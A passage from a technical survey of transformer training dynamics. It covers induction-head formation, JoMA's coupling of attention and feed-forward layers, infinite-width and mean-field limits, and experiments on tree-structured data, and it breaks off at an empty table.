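The formula is exact only when $\delta$ and the vocabulary are very large and the usual partner never appears among the distractors. Musat and colleagues estimate the error from such accidental appearances to be of order $n(1-f_r)/V_c$, where $n$ is the number of pairs in the context and $V_c$ is the number of common tokens. Their experiment had four pairs and 16 common tokens, so with $f_r=0.1$ the estimated error is about 0.2, as large as the factor itself. The value 0.19 is therefore reasonable for a large vocabulary but rough for a small model.

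### When the two strategies share a layer

The factor assumes that memorisation is already complete, but memorisation doesn't always come first. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each context held two labelled characters, one from the same class as the query, and every class kept its label throughout training.

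Both frequencies defined above were close to zero, because memorised associations were enough to answer every question. Even so, the model first learned to use the context and later lost that ability. It probably learned this because 12,800 associations take a long time to memorise, so the induction head received a strong training signal for a while.

In the hybrid strategy that replaced it, the model picked whichever label in the context it had learned to associate with the query's class, even when that label stood next to the wrong character. The switch happened almost entirely in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the models behaved almost the same, except during the initial flat stretch.

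So the strategies compete for the first layer but share the second. Singh and colleagues conclude that the slow growth of the hybrid strategy helped the induction head form. The four-coordinate model cannot represent this help, because its memorised answer goes directly from the current token to the output without using either attention layer. Its slowdown factor describes one kind of competition, and a network whose memorised answers pass through attention heads may behave quite differently.

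### Repeated pairs strengthen the signal

Natural text is bursty, meaning a word or phrase that occurs once in a document is likely to occur again. In the block-list task, burstiness $b$ is the number of times the relevant pair appears in the context. For example, the context "ab, gh, ab" with the query "a" has $b=2$.

Early in training, the query spreads its attention thinly over $n$ pairs. Each copy of the relevant pair contributes the same small gradient, and the distractors contribute zero on average because their tokens have no consistent relation to the query. With $b$ copies, the total is

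$$b\,\big(1+O(b/n)\big)$$

times the gradient from a single copy. The correction comes from the softmax, whose denominator hardly changes when a few distractors become relevant pairs. Musat and colleagues prove this for contexts with many more pairs than repeats. The memorisation factor multiplies the result separately, so in the example above, repeating the relevant pair five times would almost cancel the slowdown, since $5\times0.19=0.95$.

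Language-model training only partly matches the prediction that a gradient $b$ times larger from the start should make induction heads both appear earlier and strengthen faster. Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch size and context length fixed and varied the share of text chunks that contained a repeated word pair. More repetition made induction heads strengthen faster once they had appeared, but it didn't significantly change when they appeared.

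They also found that repetition has to be reliable. In text generated from natural word-pair statistics, they controlled how often an earlier token came back and how often the same successor followed it again. The final strength of the induction heads was more than twice as sensitive to how often the successor repeated as to how often the token did. When 10% of tokens were such repeats, induction heads formed if the old successor followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 20%. The burstiness theorem can't show this effect because the relevant pair in its task always gives the right answer.

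### Three possible circuits in three layers

An induction head can use any two layers, so a three-layer model with one head per layer has three ways to build one. Musat and colleagues used only rare tokens, which ruled out memorisation, and restricted training to the seven coordinates that make up these circuits. A prime marks a coordinate that has the same function as its unprimed counterpart, but in a different place.

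| Layers | Look back | Match | Output | Starting weights that favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Large $\beta$ and large $\beta''$ |
| 1 and 3 | $\alpha$ | $\beta'$ | $\gamma'$ | Larger $\beta$ |
| 2 and 3 | $\alpha'$ | $\beta''$ | $\gamma'$ | Large $\beta''$ |

They drew the starting values of $\beta$ and $\beta''$ at random between 0 and 0.6, set the other five coordinates to zero, and repeated this for several thousand seeds. After training, they measured the loss with only one circuit kept at a time and called the circuit with the lowest loss the winner.

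Whether a circuit wins depends on more than how large its own weights start. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 did tend to win when its own $\beta''$ was large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a larger $\beta$, which it doesn't use, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed both $\beta$ and $\beta''$ to be large.

Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuits help and hinder one another through the layers they share. The two circuits that start in layer 1 both need $\alpha$, so training either one also trains part of the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 to look back, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs it to match. A large $\beta''$ strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which then competes with the circuit in layers 1 and 3 for the last layer. That competition can give the circuit in layers 1 and 2 a chance to win.

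This would also explain why a tiny change in the starting weights could switch the winner between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and either of the other two, while the boundary between those two was gradual. The training curves appear to fit this account, but Musat and colleagues didn't test it by weakening one circuit partway through training and watching the others. The map of winners also covers only a small part of the possible starting points, since only two of the 100 coordinates that a three-layer model has on the manifold start at nonzero values. Even within that small part, the size of a circuit's own starting weights was not enough to predict whether it would win.

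## Equations for attention and feed-forward layers trained together

Most of the proofs and reductions so far leave out feed-forward layers. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *JoMA*, keep them and remove the attention variables instead. They show that in a simplified transformer block, the feed-forward weights determine the attention scores throughout training. Substituting this relation leaves equations for the feed-forward layer alone, and these equations predict which tokens the block will attend to. (JoMA stands for the joint dynamics of MLP and attention, and an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a feed-forward layer.)

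### Scanning and snapping in one layer

JoMA builds on *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by largely the same team. *Scan and Snap* analyses one attention layer followed by a linear output layer. Suppose many texts end in "is", and the next word is either "barking" or "purring". The word "dog" appears with only one of these continuations, so it is a distinct token, while "the" appears with both and is a common token.

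They prove that the attention scores of distinct tokens rise, and that the score of a common token falls if it is the only common token. Among the distinct tokens for one continuation, the most frequent one's score rises above the others. Attention therefore becomes sparse, concentrating on a few tokens.

This concentration almost stops after roughly $2K\ln M/\eta$ steps, where $K$ is the number of possible next tokens, $M$ is the number of token types and $\eta$ is the output layer's learning rate. The leading token's advantage can grow like a power of time before this point, but grows only logarithmically afterwards. In one-layer and three-layer models trained on WikiText, first-layer attention also became sparse and then froze, although the learning rate stayed constant.

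The analysis assumes very long sequences, no position information, and an output layer that learns much faster than the attention layer. It also omits the residual connection and any nonlinear feed-forward layer. JoMA includes both and lets the two layers learn at comparable speeds.

### How the attention scores follow from the feed-forward weights

In JoMA's block, $x_l$ is the frequency of token $l$ in the context, and $z_l$ is the attention score that the last token, $q$, gives to token $l$. Each hidden unit $k$ of the feed-forward layer computes

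$$h_k=\phi(w_k^\top f),\qquad f=u_q+\sum_l b_l\,u_l,\qquad b_l=\frac{x_l\,e^{z_l}}{A}.$$

The vectors $u_l$ are fixed, orthonormal embeddings, and $u_q$ enters through the residual connection. The unit's activation function is $\phi$, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In ordinary softmax attention, $A$ is the sum of the terms $x_je^{z_j}$. The simplest version of the theory, called exp attention, keeps $A$ constant.

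The equations depend on two simplifications. Training adjusts each score $z_l$ directly rather than through query and key matrices, and all training sequences end in the same token $q$.

Let $v_{kl}=w_k^\top u_l$ be the weight that unit $k$ gives to token $l$, and let $g_k$ be the training signal that reaches the unit from the layers above. With exp attention, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dv_{kl}}{dt}=\mathbb E[g_k\,\phi'_k\,b_l],\qquad \frac{dz_l}{dt}=\sum_k v_{kl}\,\mathbb E[g_k\,\phi'_k\,b_l]=\sum_k v_{kl}\frac{dv_{kl}}{dt}.$$

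The right-hand side is the derivative of half the sum of the squared weights. If everything starts at zero, integrating gives the conserved relation

$$z_l=\frac12\sum_k v_{kl}^2 .$$

A token attracts attention if the hidden units give it large weights, whether positive or negative. Attention lags behind the feed-forward layer because a weight of 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the attention score, while a weight of 2 adds 2.

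For exp attention, the relation is exact even if the training signal changes over time. With several final tokens it no longer follows, since every sequence updates the feed-forward weights but only those ending in $q$ update $q$'s scores. For softmax attention the relation becomes

$$z_l=\frac12\sum_k\big(v_{kl}^2-\|v_k\|^2\,\bar b_l\big),$$

where $\bar b_l$ is the average attention to token $l$. This version requires $\bar b_l$ to stay constant, which is an awkward assumption in a theory of how attention changes. Even so, in simulations with linear units, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the actual scores.

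### Linear units make attention ever sparser

To solve the equations, Tian and colleagues assume that averages involving the training signal $g_k$ stay constant. They argue that this holds when the other layers are frozen, and holds approximately when they change slowly. However, the assumption ignores that a real training signal also weakens as the model's predictions improve.

For one linear hidden unit, the conserved relation gives

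$$\frac{dv_l}{dt}=\Delta_l\,e^{v_l^2/2},\qquad \Delta_l=\mathbb E[g\,x_l],$$

with the constant $A$ absorbed into the unit of time. The signal $\Delta_l$ is large for tokens that are both frequent and informative. The solution satisfies

$$\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{v_l}{\sqrt2}\right)=\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\Delta_l\,t .$$

(The published theorem has $v_l/2$ inside the error function, but integrating the equation gives $v_l/\sqrt2$.) The error function never exceeds 1, so a positive weight diverges at time $1.25/\Delta_l$. The weight of the token with the strongest signal diverges first, while the other weights are still finite, so attention ends up entirely on that token. This agrees with the narrowing in *Scan and Snap*.

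### Nonlinear units let weaker tokens catch up

With a nonlinear activation, the training signal depends on the weights even if $g_k$ is constant. Tian and colleagues assume that the inputs form symmetric clusters and that the unit responds mainly to one of them. Close to the solution, its weights then follow

$$\frac{dv_l}{dt}\;\propto\;(\mu_l-v_l)\,e^{v_l^2/2},$$

where $\mu_l$ reflects how often token $l$ occurs in that cluster. Each weight now stops at its own target $\mu_l$. The exponential factor, which comes from attention, makes weights with large targets arrive sooner. Tian and colleagues prove that, near convergence, the logarithm of the relative error falls at a rate proportional to $e^{\mu_l^2/2}$.

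This example has one strong and one weak token. Their signals $\Delta$ are 3 and 2 in the linear equation, and their targets $\mu$ are 3 and 2 in the nonlinear one, so the two equations start at the same speed. The attention columns show the weak token's share of attention when each token occurs once.

| Time | Linear: strong, weak | Attention to weak token | Nonlinear: strong, weak | Attention to weak token |
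|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 50% | 0, 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 47% | 0.6, 0.4 | 48% |
| 0.4 | 2.0, 0.9 | 16% | 1.2, 0.7 | 38% |
| 0.42 | infinite, 1.0 | 0% | 1.3, 0.7 | 37% |
| 0.7 | | | 3.0, 1.2 | 2% |
| 1.0 | | | 3.0, 1.7 | 4% |
| 1.5 | | | 3.0, 2.0 | 7% |

In the nonlinear case, attention is sparsest when the strong token reaches its target and the weak one is only 60% of the way there. As the weak token catches up, its share of attention recovers from 2% to almost 8%. JoMA's main prediction is that attention follows this pattern, first becoming sparse and then spreading out again.

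The size of the rebound depends heavily on the size of the weights. Tian and colleagues derive the nonlinear equation for weight vectors of length one. Rescaling the targets to that length changes them from 3 and 2 to 0.83 and 0.55, which shrinks the rebound to well under 0.1 percentage points. A visible rebound needs larger weights or many hidden units that favour the same tokens, because the units' squared weights add up in the conserved relation.

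### From token pairs to a hierarchy

In a single layer, the late spread of attention has no obvious benefit. Tian and colleagues argue that it matters in deeper models when the data has a hierarchical structure. They model this structure as a tree of hidden binary variables. The class of the text is at the top, each variable influences the ones below it, and the variables at the bottom determine which tokens appear.

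Suppose the tree has $L$ levels and two tokens have their nearest common ancestor $H$ levels up. Tian and colleagues derive an exact formula for how often one token appears when the other does. If each variable almost always copies its parent and most variables are rarely active, it simplifies to

$$P(\text{token } l \text{ appears}\mid \text{token } m \text{ appears})\approx 1-\frac HL .$$

In a tree with five levels, the probability is about 0.8 for tokens that share an immediate parent and 0.2 for tokens whose nearest common ancestor is four levels up.

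During training, the first layer groups tokens that share a nearby ancestor early, because they co-occur often, and a hidden unit comes to represent that ancestor. The next layer takes these units as inputs and can group those for neighbouring branches, which also co-occur often. Attention between distant tokens grows slowly, so the higher layers have time to connect them through shared ancestors before the first layer learns a direct link.

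Tian and colleagues prove the co-occurrence formula, but it describes the data rather than a transformer. Their theorem about convergence speeds covers only the simplified equation for one block. They do not prove that hidden units learn the ancestors or that the layers learn in this order.

Tian and colleagues checked whether hidden units in trained three-layer transformers matched the hidden variables. With 20 classes and two children per variable, the best-matching unit had an average correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with its variable at the lowest level and about 0.8 one level up. With 50 classes, the correlation at the higher level fell as low as 0.55. These correlations were measured after training, so they don't show the order of learning. Choosing the best match among many units also inflates them, and the paper gives no comparable figures for an untrained network.

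### Does attention spread out again in real models?

The evidence from 2023 is mixed. Tian and colleagues trained transformers on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and measured attention entropy, which is high when attention is spread evenly. In one-layer models, entropy fell and then rose, as the theory predicts. In deeper models, the top layers showed a similar curve, but the lower layers did not. Higher learning rates made attention extremely sparse. The runs that showed the predicted rebound in entropy had the lowest validation loss.

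Tian and colleagues also examined saved checkpoints of larger models: OPT-2.7B and Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Attention entropy fell and rebounded less distinctly in these models. The stable rank of the feed-forward layer's input matrix, which measures how many directions the matrix uses substantially, gave a clearer signal. It fell and recovered in the top layers but only fell in the bottom ones. This indirectly supports the prediction, because the theory ties attention to these weights.

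A later measurement supports the initial narrowing but not the rebound. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found that attention entropy in OLMo-1B fell throughout pretraining, steeply at first and then gradually. They summed the entropy over all layers, so they could have missed a rebound confined to the top layers.

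*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links the narrowing of attention to learning in a smaller experiment that trains a one-layer transformer with eight heads to apply a linear map. The attention entropy of two heads dropped while the error on one row of the map fell to zero, and these heads had learned the attention pattern for that row. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) cites JoMA's sparse-then-dense pattern as background, but it studies how trained models process text and doesn't test the pattern.

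### Training the query and key matrices

The conserved relation relies on training the attention scores directly. In a real transformer, the scores come from query and key matrices, and changing either matrix changes many scores at once. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, work out which quantities gradient flow conserves in that case. For a single-head attention layer, all of them are functions of

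$$QQ^\top-KK^\top\qquad\text{and}\qquad VV^\top-OO^\top,$$

where $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ are the query, key, value and output matrices. These quantities link queries to keys and values to outputs, but they do not link attention to the feed-forward layer. The result doesn't rule out a more complicated law that spans both layers, but JoMA's simple relation no longer follows.

Whether such quantities are conserved also depends on the optimizer. Marcotte and colleagues show that under stochastic gradient descent, they can drift by an amount that grows with the number of steps and the square of the step size. In numerical checks of a simplified version of Adam, they found no conserved quantities in an attention layer except in a one-dimensional case. Since language models are usually trained with Adam or similar methods, JoMA's relation is at best approximate for them.

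Part of JoMA's account still holds when the model learns its query and key matrices. *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains the query, key and value matrices together with a linear feed-forward layer, all from random weights. The model must decide whether a text contains both of two target words. One common word appears in every text.

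They prove that in the first phase of training, the feed-forward layer learns while attention barely changes. The feed-forward layer gives each target word a positive weight and the common word a negative one, so the total is positive only if both targets are present. The model then classifies every training example correctly, but its loss is still large. In the second phase, attention and the feed-forward layer change together. The target words attend more to each other and less to the common word, and the loss falls almost to zero.

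The order agrees with JoMA, where attention scores grow with the square of the feed-forward weights and therefore start slowly. The gain for informative words and the loss for a common word match *Scan and Snap*. Because the feed-forward layer is linear, the result can't show whether nonlinear units make attention spread out again.

### What the theory loses without feed-forward layers

Leaving out the hidden feed-forward units makes complete convergence proofs easier. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train the value and attention weights of a one-layer model together. They prove that the excess loss after $T$ steps is proportional to $1/T$, with matching upper and lower bounds. The model has an activation function on its output but no hidden units, and its attention depends only on position. *Transformers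 Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) also proves convergence when the value and attention matrices train together, using symmetry to reduce the problem to two numbers.

Neither model has hidden units that can represent a group of tokens and pass it to the next layer, so JoMA's account of hierarchies cannot apply to either. The n-gram proof of Chen and colleagues does include a feed-forward layer that selects which heads' outputs to compare, but that layer is trained in a separate stage.

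JoMA's input $x$ records how often each token occurs but not where, and its attention scores depend only on which tokens are involved. The block it models therefore can't learn a previous-token head, so JoMA does not explain how an induction head forms. The attention-only proofs explain how heads learn to find the right position, while JoMA describes how the features that hidden units learn can redirect attention. No analysis described here covers both processes together in a multi-layer transformer.

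## Limits of infinite width, many heads and great depth

Theorists can analyze transformers with both attention and feed-forward layers, training every weight at once, if they let the network grow without bound. Training in a finite network depends on its particular random initial weights. As the network grows, sums over those weights settle to fixed averages, much as the average of many dice rolls settles near 3.5. These averages follow deterministic equations, even though individual weights remain unpredictable.

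### Frozen or changing attention

The equations depend on the scaling, meaning how the outputs and learning rates change with the size of the network. Suppose a one-layer model's output is a scaled sum over $H$ heads, and training has to change it by 1. If every head's contribution shifts by $\delta$ in the same direction, the output changes by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt H}\cdot H\delta=\sqrt H\,\delta\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac1H\cdot H\delta=\delta ,$$

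depending on whether the sum carries a factor of $1/\sqrt H$ or $1/H$.

With $1/\sqrt H$ scaling and 10,000 heads, each head only has to move by 0.01. In the limit, the output changes but no head's attention pattern does. Theorists call this the kernel regime because training reduces to regression with a fixed kernel. The kernel measures similarity between inputs and is determined by the initial weights. $1/H$ scaling gives the feature-learning regime, in which each head has to move by an amount of order 1 however many heads there are, so attention patterns can change.

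A composed circuit requires feature learning. A model in the kernel regime can lower its loss by recombining the random attention patterns it started with, but it can't turn a head into a previous-token head.

### Scaling heads, head size and depth

Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, study a transformer with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer. Each head's keys and queries contain $N$ numbers, so the residual stream has $NH$. Two exponents, each between 1/2 and 1, set the scaling:

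$$\text{attention score}=\frac{k\cdot q}{N^{\alpha_A}},\qquad x\leftarrow x+\frac{\beta_0}{L^{\alpha_L}}\,(\text{attention or feed-forward output}).$$

Standard transformers use $\alpha_A=1/2$. A scheme called μP, which aims to keep training similar across model sizes, uses $\alpha_A=1$ instead. The number of heads has no free exponent. The model divides its final output by $NH$ instead of $\sqrt{NH}$, which puts it in the feature-learning regime. The learning rate for stochastic gradient descent grows as $NHL^{2\alpha_L-1}$ to match.

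Bordelon and colleagues use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces many interacting units with one typical unit responding to the average of the rest. It tracks kernels such as

$$\frac{1}{NH}\,x_s(t)\cdot x_{s'}(t'),$$

which measures how similar the residual stream at position $s$ and training step $t$ is to that at position $s'$ and step $t'$. The theory also tracks similar averages for gradients, keys, queries and values, and the attention scores. Response functions record how strongly a variable reacts to an earlier disturbance. The theory needs them because the same initial matrices act on both the forward signal and the gradient.

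| What grows | Scaling | Query and key weights | Heads in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head size $N$ | $\alpha_A=1$ | Learn | Become identical |
| Number of heads $H$ | Any $\alpha_A$ | Learn | Keep a spread |
| $H$ and depth $L$ | $\alpha_L=1$ | Learn | Keep a spread |
| $H$ and depth $L$ | $\alpha_L<1$ | Effectively frozen | Differ through their initial weights |

### Why large heads become alike

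Take one key and one query in a head, with independent random entries of mean 0 and variance 1. With $\alpha_A=1$, their score $k\cdot q/N$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt N$, so all heads start with nearly the same score. A gradient step moves the key towards the query and the query towards the key. If $c$ is the strength of the training signal, the new score is

$$\frac{(k+cq)\cdot(q+ck)}{N}=(1+c^2)\frac{k\cdot q}{N}+c\,\frac{|k|^2+|q|^2}{N}\;\longrightarrow\;2c .$$

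With $c=0.5$, every head's score ends up near 1. The standard deviation across heads is about 0.8 for $N=4$, 0.4 for $N=16$ and 0.05 for $N=1{,}024$.

The calculation assumes that $c$ is the same in every head. Bordelon and colleagues justify this by induction over training steps, arguing that if the heads' averages are equal up to one step, they are also equal at the next. The signal $c$ starts at zero in the limit because a head's random output is unrelated to the gradient. The value and output weights therefore have to change first, which fits the order in which Bietti and colleagues saw an induction head form.

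Adding more heads of a fixed size, by contrast, does not change the spread, which for $N=4$ is 0.8 with ten heads or a million. Only the average over heads becomes predictable, and the residual stream depends on the heads only through such averages. Given these averages, each head follows its own random path, independently of the others.

With the standard $\alpha_A=1/2$, initial scores have a standard deviation of 1 at any head size, so even large heads start out different from each other. But Bordelon and colleagues show that this scaling has no stable large-$N$ limit under stochastic gradient descent. It requires larger initial key and query weights, which make the backward signals grow without bound after two or more steps.

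The collapse also depends on the order of limits. The theory fixes the number of training steps before letting $N$ grow. Yüksel and colleagues showed that small differences between heads can grow exponentially. If they do, initial differences of order $1/\sqrt N$ would take a time of order $\log N$ to become visible. A large but finite model might therefore separate its heads after the period that the limit describes.

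### The trade-off in very deep models

At the start of training, $L$ random layer outputs of size $L^{-\alpha_L}$ add up to about $L^{1/2-\alpha_L}$. Training the query and key weights changes each layer's attention scores by about $L^{\alpha_L-1}$. With 64 layers and $\alpha_L=1/2$, the initial sum is of order 1, but the scores change by only about 1/8. With $\alpha_L=1$, the scores change by order 1, so the layers can learn, but the initial sum is only about 1/8.

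At $\alpha_L=1/2$ the residual stream still changes, because many tiny updates add up across layers. These changes can alter the attention patterns even though the weights that compute the patterns are effectively frozen. If $N$ is also infinite, changes in the residual stream no longer alter the attention patterns. All attention scores stay at zero, so every head averages uniformly over the positions throughout training.

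Attention weights can therefore learn in an infinitely deep model only if $\alpha_L=1$. Even then, a single layer changes the residual stream by order $1/L$, so an ordinary two-layer induction head would probably have to be spread over many layers.

### How closely finite models follow the limits

Bordelon and colleagues trained vision transformers with 16 heads per layer for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5M, a collection of small images. The variance of attention across heads fell as $1/N^2$ with $\alpha_A=1$, faster than in the calculation above, but didn't fall with $\alpha_A=1/2$.

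They also compared two-layer models with the averaged output of the widest models, which stood in for the infinite-head limit. Early in training, the squared difference fell as $1/H$ as the number of heads $H$ grew, but later in training it fell more slowly with $H$. Deeper models with $\alpha_L=1$ learned slowly at first, as predicted, and ended with kernels similar to those of shallower ones.

Bordelon and colleagues trained language models on C4, a collection of web text, for 10,000 steps with Adam. They started from a model with heads of size $N=8$, $H=8$ heads and $L=4$ layers, and increased each dimension separately, up to heads of size 128, 128 heads or 64 layers. More heads lowered the loss with both $\alpha_A=1$ and $\alpha_A=1/2$. Larger heads helped considerably more with $\alpha_A=1/2$ than with $\alpha_A=1$, which is consistent with a benefit from diverse heads. More layers hardly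 lowered the loss.

The training loss only approached about 5, which is poor for a language model, and the exact theory covers stochastic gradient descent rather than Adam. The variation these tests measure also doesn't show that heads specialize, because heads can differ by keeping some of their initial randomness without any of them learning a useful role.

### The starting point under standard scaling

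*Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) works out what a randomly initialized attention layer computes with finitely many heads and the standard $1/\sqrt n$ scaling, where $n$ is the width. Earlier theories obtained Gaussian outputs by using either infinitely many heads or $1/n$ scaling, which sends all scores to zero.

In the limit that Sakai and colleagues study, the attention scores remain random, and the output is Gaussian given the scores but not overall. Suppose a head averages two independent values, each with variance 1. The output has variance 1/2 if the head attends to both equally, and variance 1 if it attends to only one. Random attention therefore produces a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. Summing over infinitely many heads averages out this variation and makes the output Gaussian.

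Simulations agree with the predicted distribution when the width is large enough. Since practical transformers have between 1 and 128 heads per layer, that distribution describes their starting point better than the infinite-head Gaussian does. However, the result assumes that each head's keys and queries are as wide as the residual stream, which is unusual in multi-head models. The result also covers only initialization, so it doesn't show whether training preserves the differences between heads.

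### Training a distribution of heads

Two theories from 2026 replace the heads in a layer with a probability distribution $\rho$ over their parameters $\theta$. If $\varphi_\theta[\mu](x)$ is the output of one head at token $x$ in a context $\mu$, the layer computes

$$\Phi_\rho[\mu](x)=\int\varphi_\theta[\mu](x)\,d\rho(\theta).$$

Training moves each head in the direction that lowers the loss, which shifts $\rho$. These theories also represent the context as a distribution, so they can handle any number of tokens.

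Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, give each depth its own distribution of heads, so early layers can look back at earlier tokens and later layers can match tokens. They prove that gradient flow has exactly one solution if the initial value matrices are bounded. Liu and Herty (2026), in *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, prove existence and uniqueness for a model with weight decay in which all depths share one distribution, so every layer has the same mix of heads.

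Liu and Herty also bound the error from using finitely many heads, which is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log H}{H}} .$$

Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.46 for the 12 heads in a layer of the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.19 for 128 heads. It applies to the forward pass when the heads are independent samples from a fixed distribution. It doesn't show that a finite model stays close to the infinite one during training.

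### When the loss reaches its minimum

For a single attention layer, Liu and Herty prove that training converges from any starting distribution of heads. The layer's output is a weighted average over the heads, so an equal mixture of two distributions gives an output midway between theirs. With a convex loss, this rules out bad local minima. The theorem also requires random noise in training and a further condition, which strong enough weight decay guarantees. Training then converges exponentially to the minimum of the regularized loss.

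This argument fails when heads compose across layers. Let $a$ be the strength of the previous-token heads in one layer and $b$ the strength of the matching heads in the next, so that the circuit's output is $ab$. Models with $(a,b)=(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both output 0. An equal mixture of the two has $a=b=\tfrac12$ and outputs 1/4, although the average of their outputs is 0.

For deep models, both theories guarantee convergence only near a good starting point. With $n$ training examples, the theorem of Barboni and colleagues states that

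$$\mathcal L(\rho_0)<C\frac{\lambda_0^3}{n^3}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathcal L(\rho_t)\le\mathcal L(\rho_0)\,e^{-C\lambda_0t/n}.$$

Here $\lambda_0$ measures how independently the model can adjust its outputs for different training tokens by changing only the value matrices. If $\lambda_0$ stays the same, training on ten times as many examples requires an initial loss a thousand times smaller.

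Barboni and colleagues show that the underlying independence condition typically holds for randomly drawn tokens. But their proof uses only the gradient on the value matrices, and the heads stay close to their initialization. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on attention learning anything, although the model allows attention to change.

Liu and Herty prove a similar local result for squared loss, assuming that the relevant kernel varies smoothly with the heads' parameters. They describe the gap between global convergence for one layer and local convergence for deep models as an open problem. Their theory also omits the causal mask.

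*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) removes the small-loss condition for a single attention layer but assumes that training converges. Under further technical conditions, the limit must then be a global minimum. If training converged anywhere else, some initial heads would lie in a region where their weights kept growing, which contradicts convergence. This argument requires the initial distribution to cover every possible setting of a head's parameters, which a finite number of heads cannot do.

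### The contrast with the kernel regime

Guarantees are easier to prove in the kernel regime, where attention barely changes during training. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, analyse a shallow transformer with independent heads in this regime. The required width grows only logarithmically with the number of training examples, and the optimization error doesn't depend on the sequence length. In recurrent networks, that error can grow exponentially with length. The drawback is that the transformer needs more memory as the context gets longer.

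By contrast, the time needed to form an induction head on Muşat and colleagues' label-recall task grows with the square of the context length. These results don't conflict, because kernel-regime guarantees generally concern functions that a model can fit with small changes to its random initial heads, so no head has to learn which position to attend to.

### Room for circuits in an infinite model

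Heads can specialize most when there are infinitely many of them and each has a fixed size, because they start with different patterns and can follow different paths. A very deep model also needs $\alpha_L=1$ for this. If the heads are instead infinitely large, those within a layer become identical, though different layers can still learn different roles. An induction head could still form if every first-layer head looked one token back and every second-layer head matched the current token to earlier occurrences, but a circuit that needs two different heads in the same layer could not.

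Even the infinite-head limit can fail to describe a circuit that depends on one exceptional head. If a layer averages over $H$ heads with outputs of bounded size, a single head contributes at most order $1/H$, which vanishes as $H$ grows. Only groups that make up a fixed share of the heads still contribute in the limit. In the small transformer that Singh and colleagues studied, however, the strongest induction head was nearly enough by itself.

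A convergence theorem doesn't show which circuit forms either, because several circuits can reach the same loss. In the three-layer model of Musat and colleagues, a guarantee of low loss would hold for all three induction circuits. Finding out which one forms would require tracking the distribution of heads at each depth, for example by measuring what share attends to the previous token. Dynamical mean-field theory describes these distributions in principle, but Bordelon and colleagues found that solving its equations for realistic models took too much computation, so they trained large finite networks instead.

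## Experiments on tree-structured data: does each layer learn one level?

When researchers generate sequences from a hidden tree, they know the exact structure of the data, so they can more easily find out what a finite network has learned. They can also test JoMA's unproven idea that lower layers group tokens that often occur together and higher layers combine the groups.

Whether training learns the levels of the tree in order, starting at the bottom, and whether each level ends up in its own layer are separate questions that need separate evidence. Training could learn the levels in order without giving each its own layer, for example if every layer changed a little with each new level.

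### A hidden tree and the exact way to read it

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generate each sequence from a single root symbol. The root produces two children, each child produces two of its own, and after $\ell$ rounds the $2^\ell$ symbols at the bottom, called leaves, form the sequence. A fixed table $M_{abc}$ gives the probability that parent $a$ produces the pair $(b,c)$. Each pair has at most one possible parent, so the leaves and the table together determine the whole tree.

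If one leaf is hidden, the best possible prediction comes from belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities (called messages) along the branches. On the way up, each parent combines the messages from its two children:

$$\nu_{\text{parent}}(a)\;\propto\;\sum_{b,c}M_{abc}\,\nu_{\text{left}}(b)\,\nu_{\text{right}}(c).$$

A second pass carries the combined information back down to the hidden leaf.

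For example, take a two-level tree with symbols A and B, where the root is equally likely to be A or B. A produces AA with probability 0.9 and BB with probability 0.1, while B produces AB or BA with probability 0.5 each. Suppose the first three leaves are A, B, B and the fourth is hidden.

Only B can produce AB, so the left parent is B. On the right, the hidden leaf sends a message of 1/2 for each symbol. Parent A would have to produce BB, which gives $0.1\times\tfrac12=0.05$. Parent B would have to produce BA, which gives $0.5\times\tfrac12=0.25$. Scaled to add up to one, the message from the right parent is 1/6 for A and 5/6 for B.

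The next step up gives $0.1\times\tfrac56$ for root A and $0.5\times\tfrac16$ for root B, which are equal. Root A would make the hidden leaf A, and root B would make it B, so the leaf is A or B with probability 1/2 each.

### Removing the upper levels

To find out which levels a model uses, Garnier-Brun and colleagues filter the tree by drawing the symbols at level $k$ independently given the root, while keeping each symbol's own probability given the root unchanged. Below level $k$, the tree grows as usual. At $k=0$ the tree is unfiltered, and at $k=\ell$ the leaves are independent given the root.

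Each value of $k$ has its own version of belief propagation, and the versions can disagree about the same sequence. In the example above, they give these probabilities that the hidden leaf is A:

| Structure assumed | Probability of A |
|---|---|
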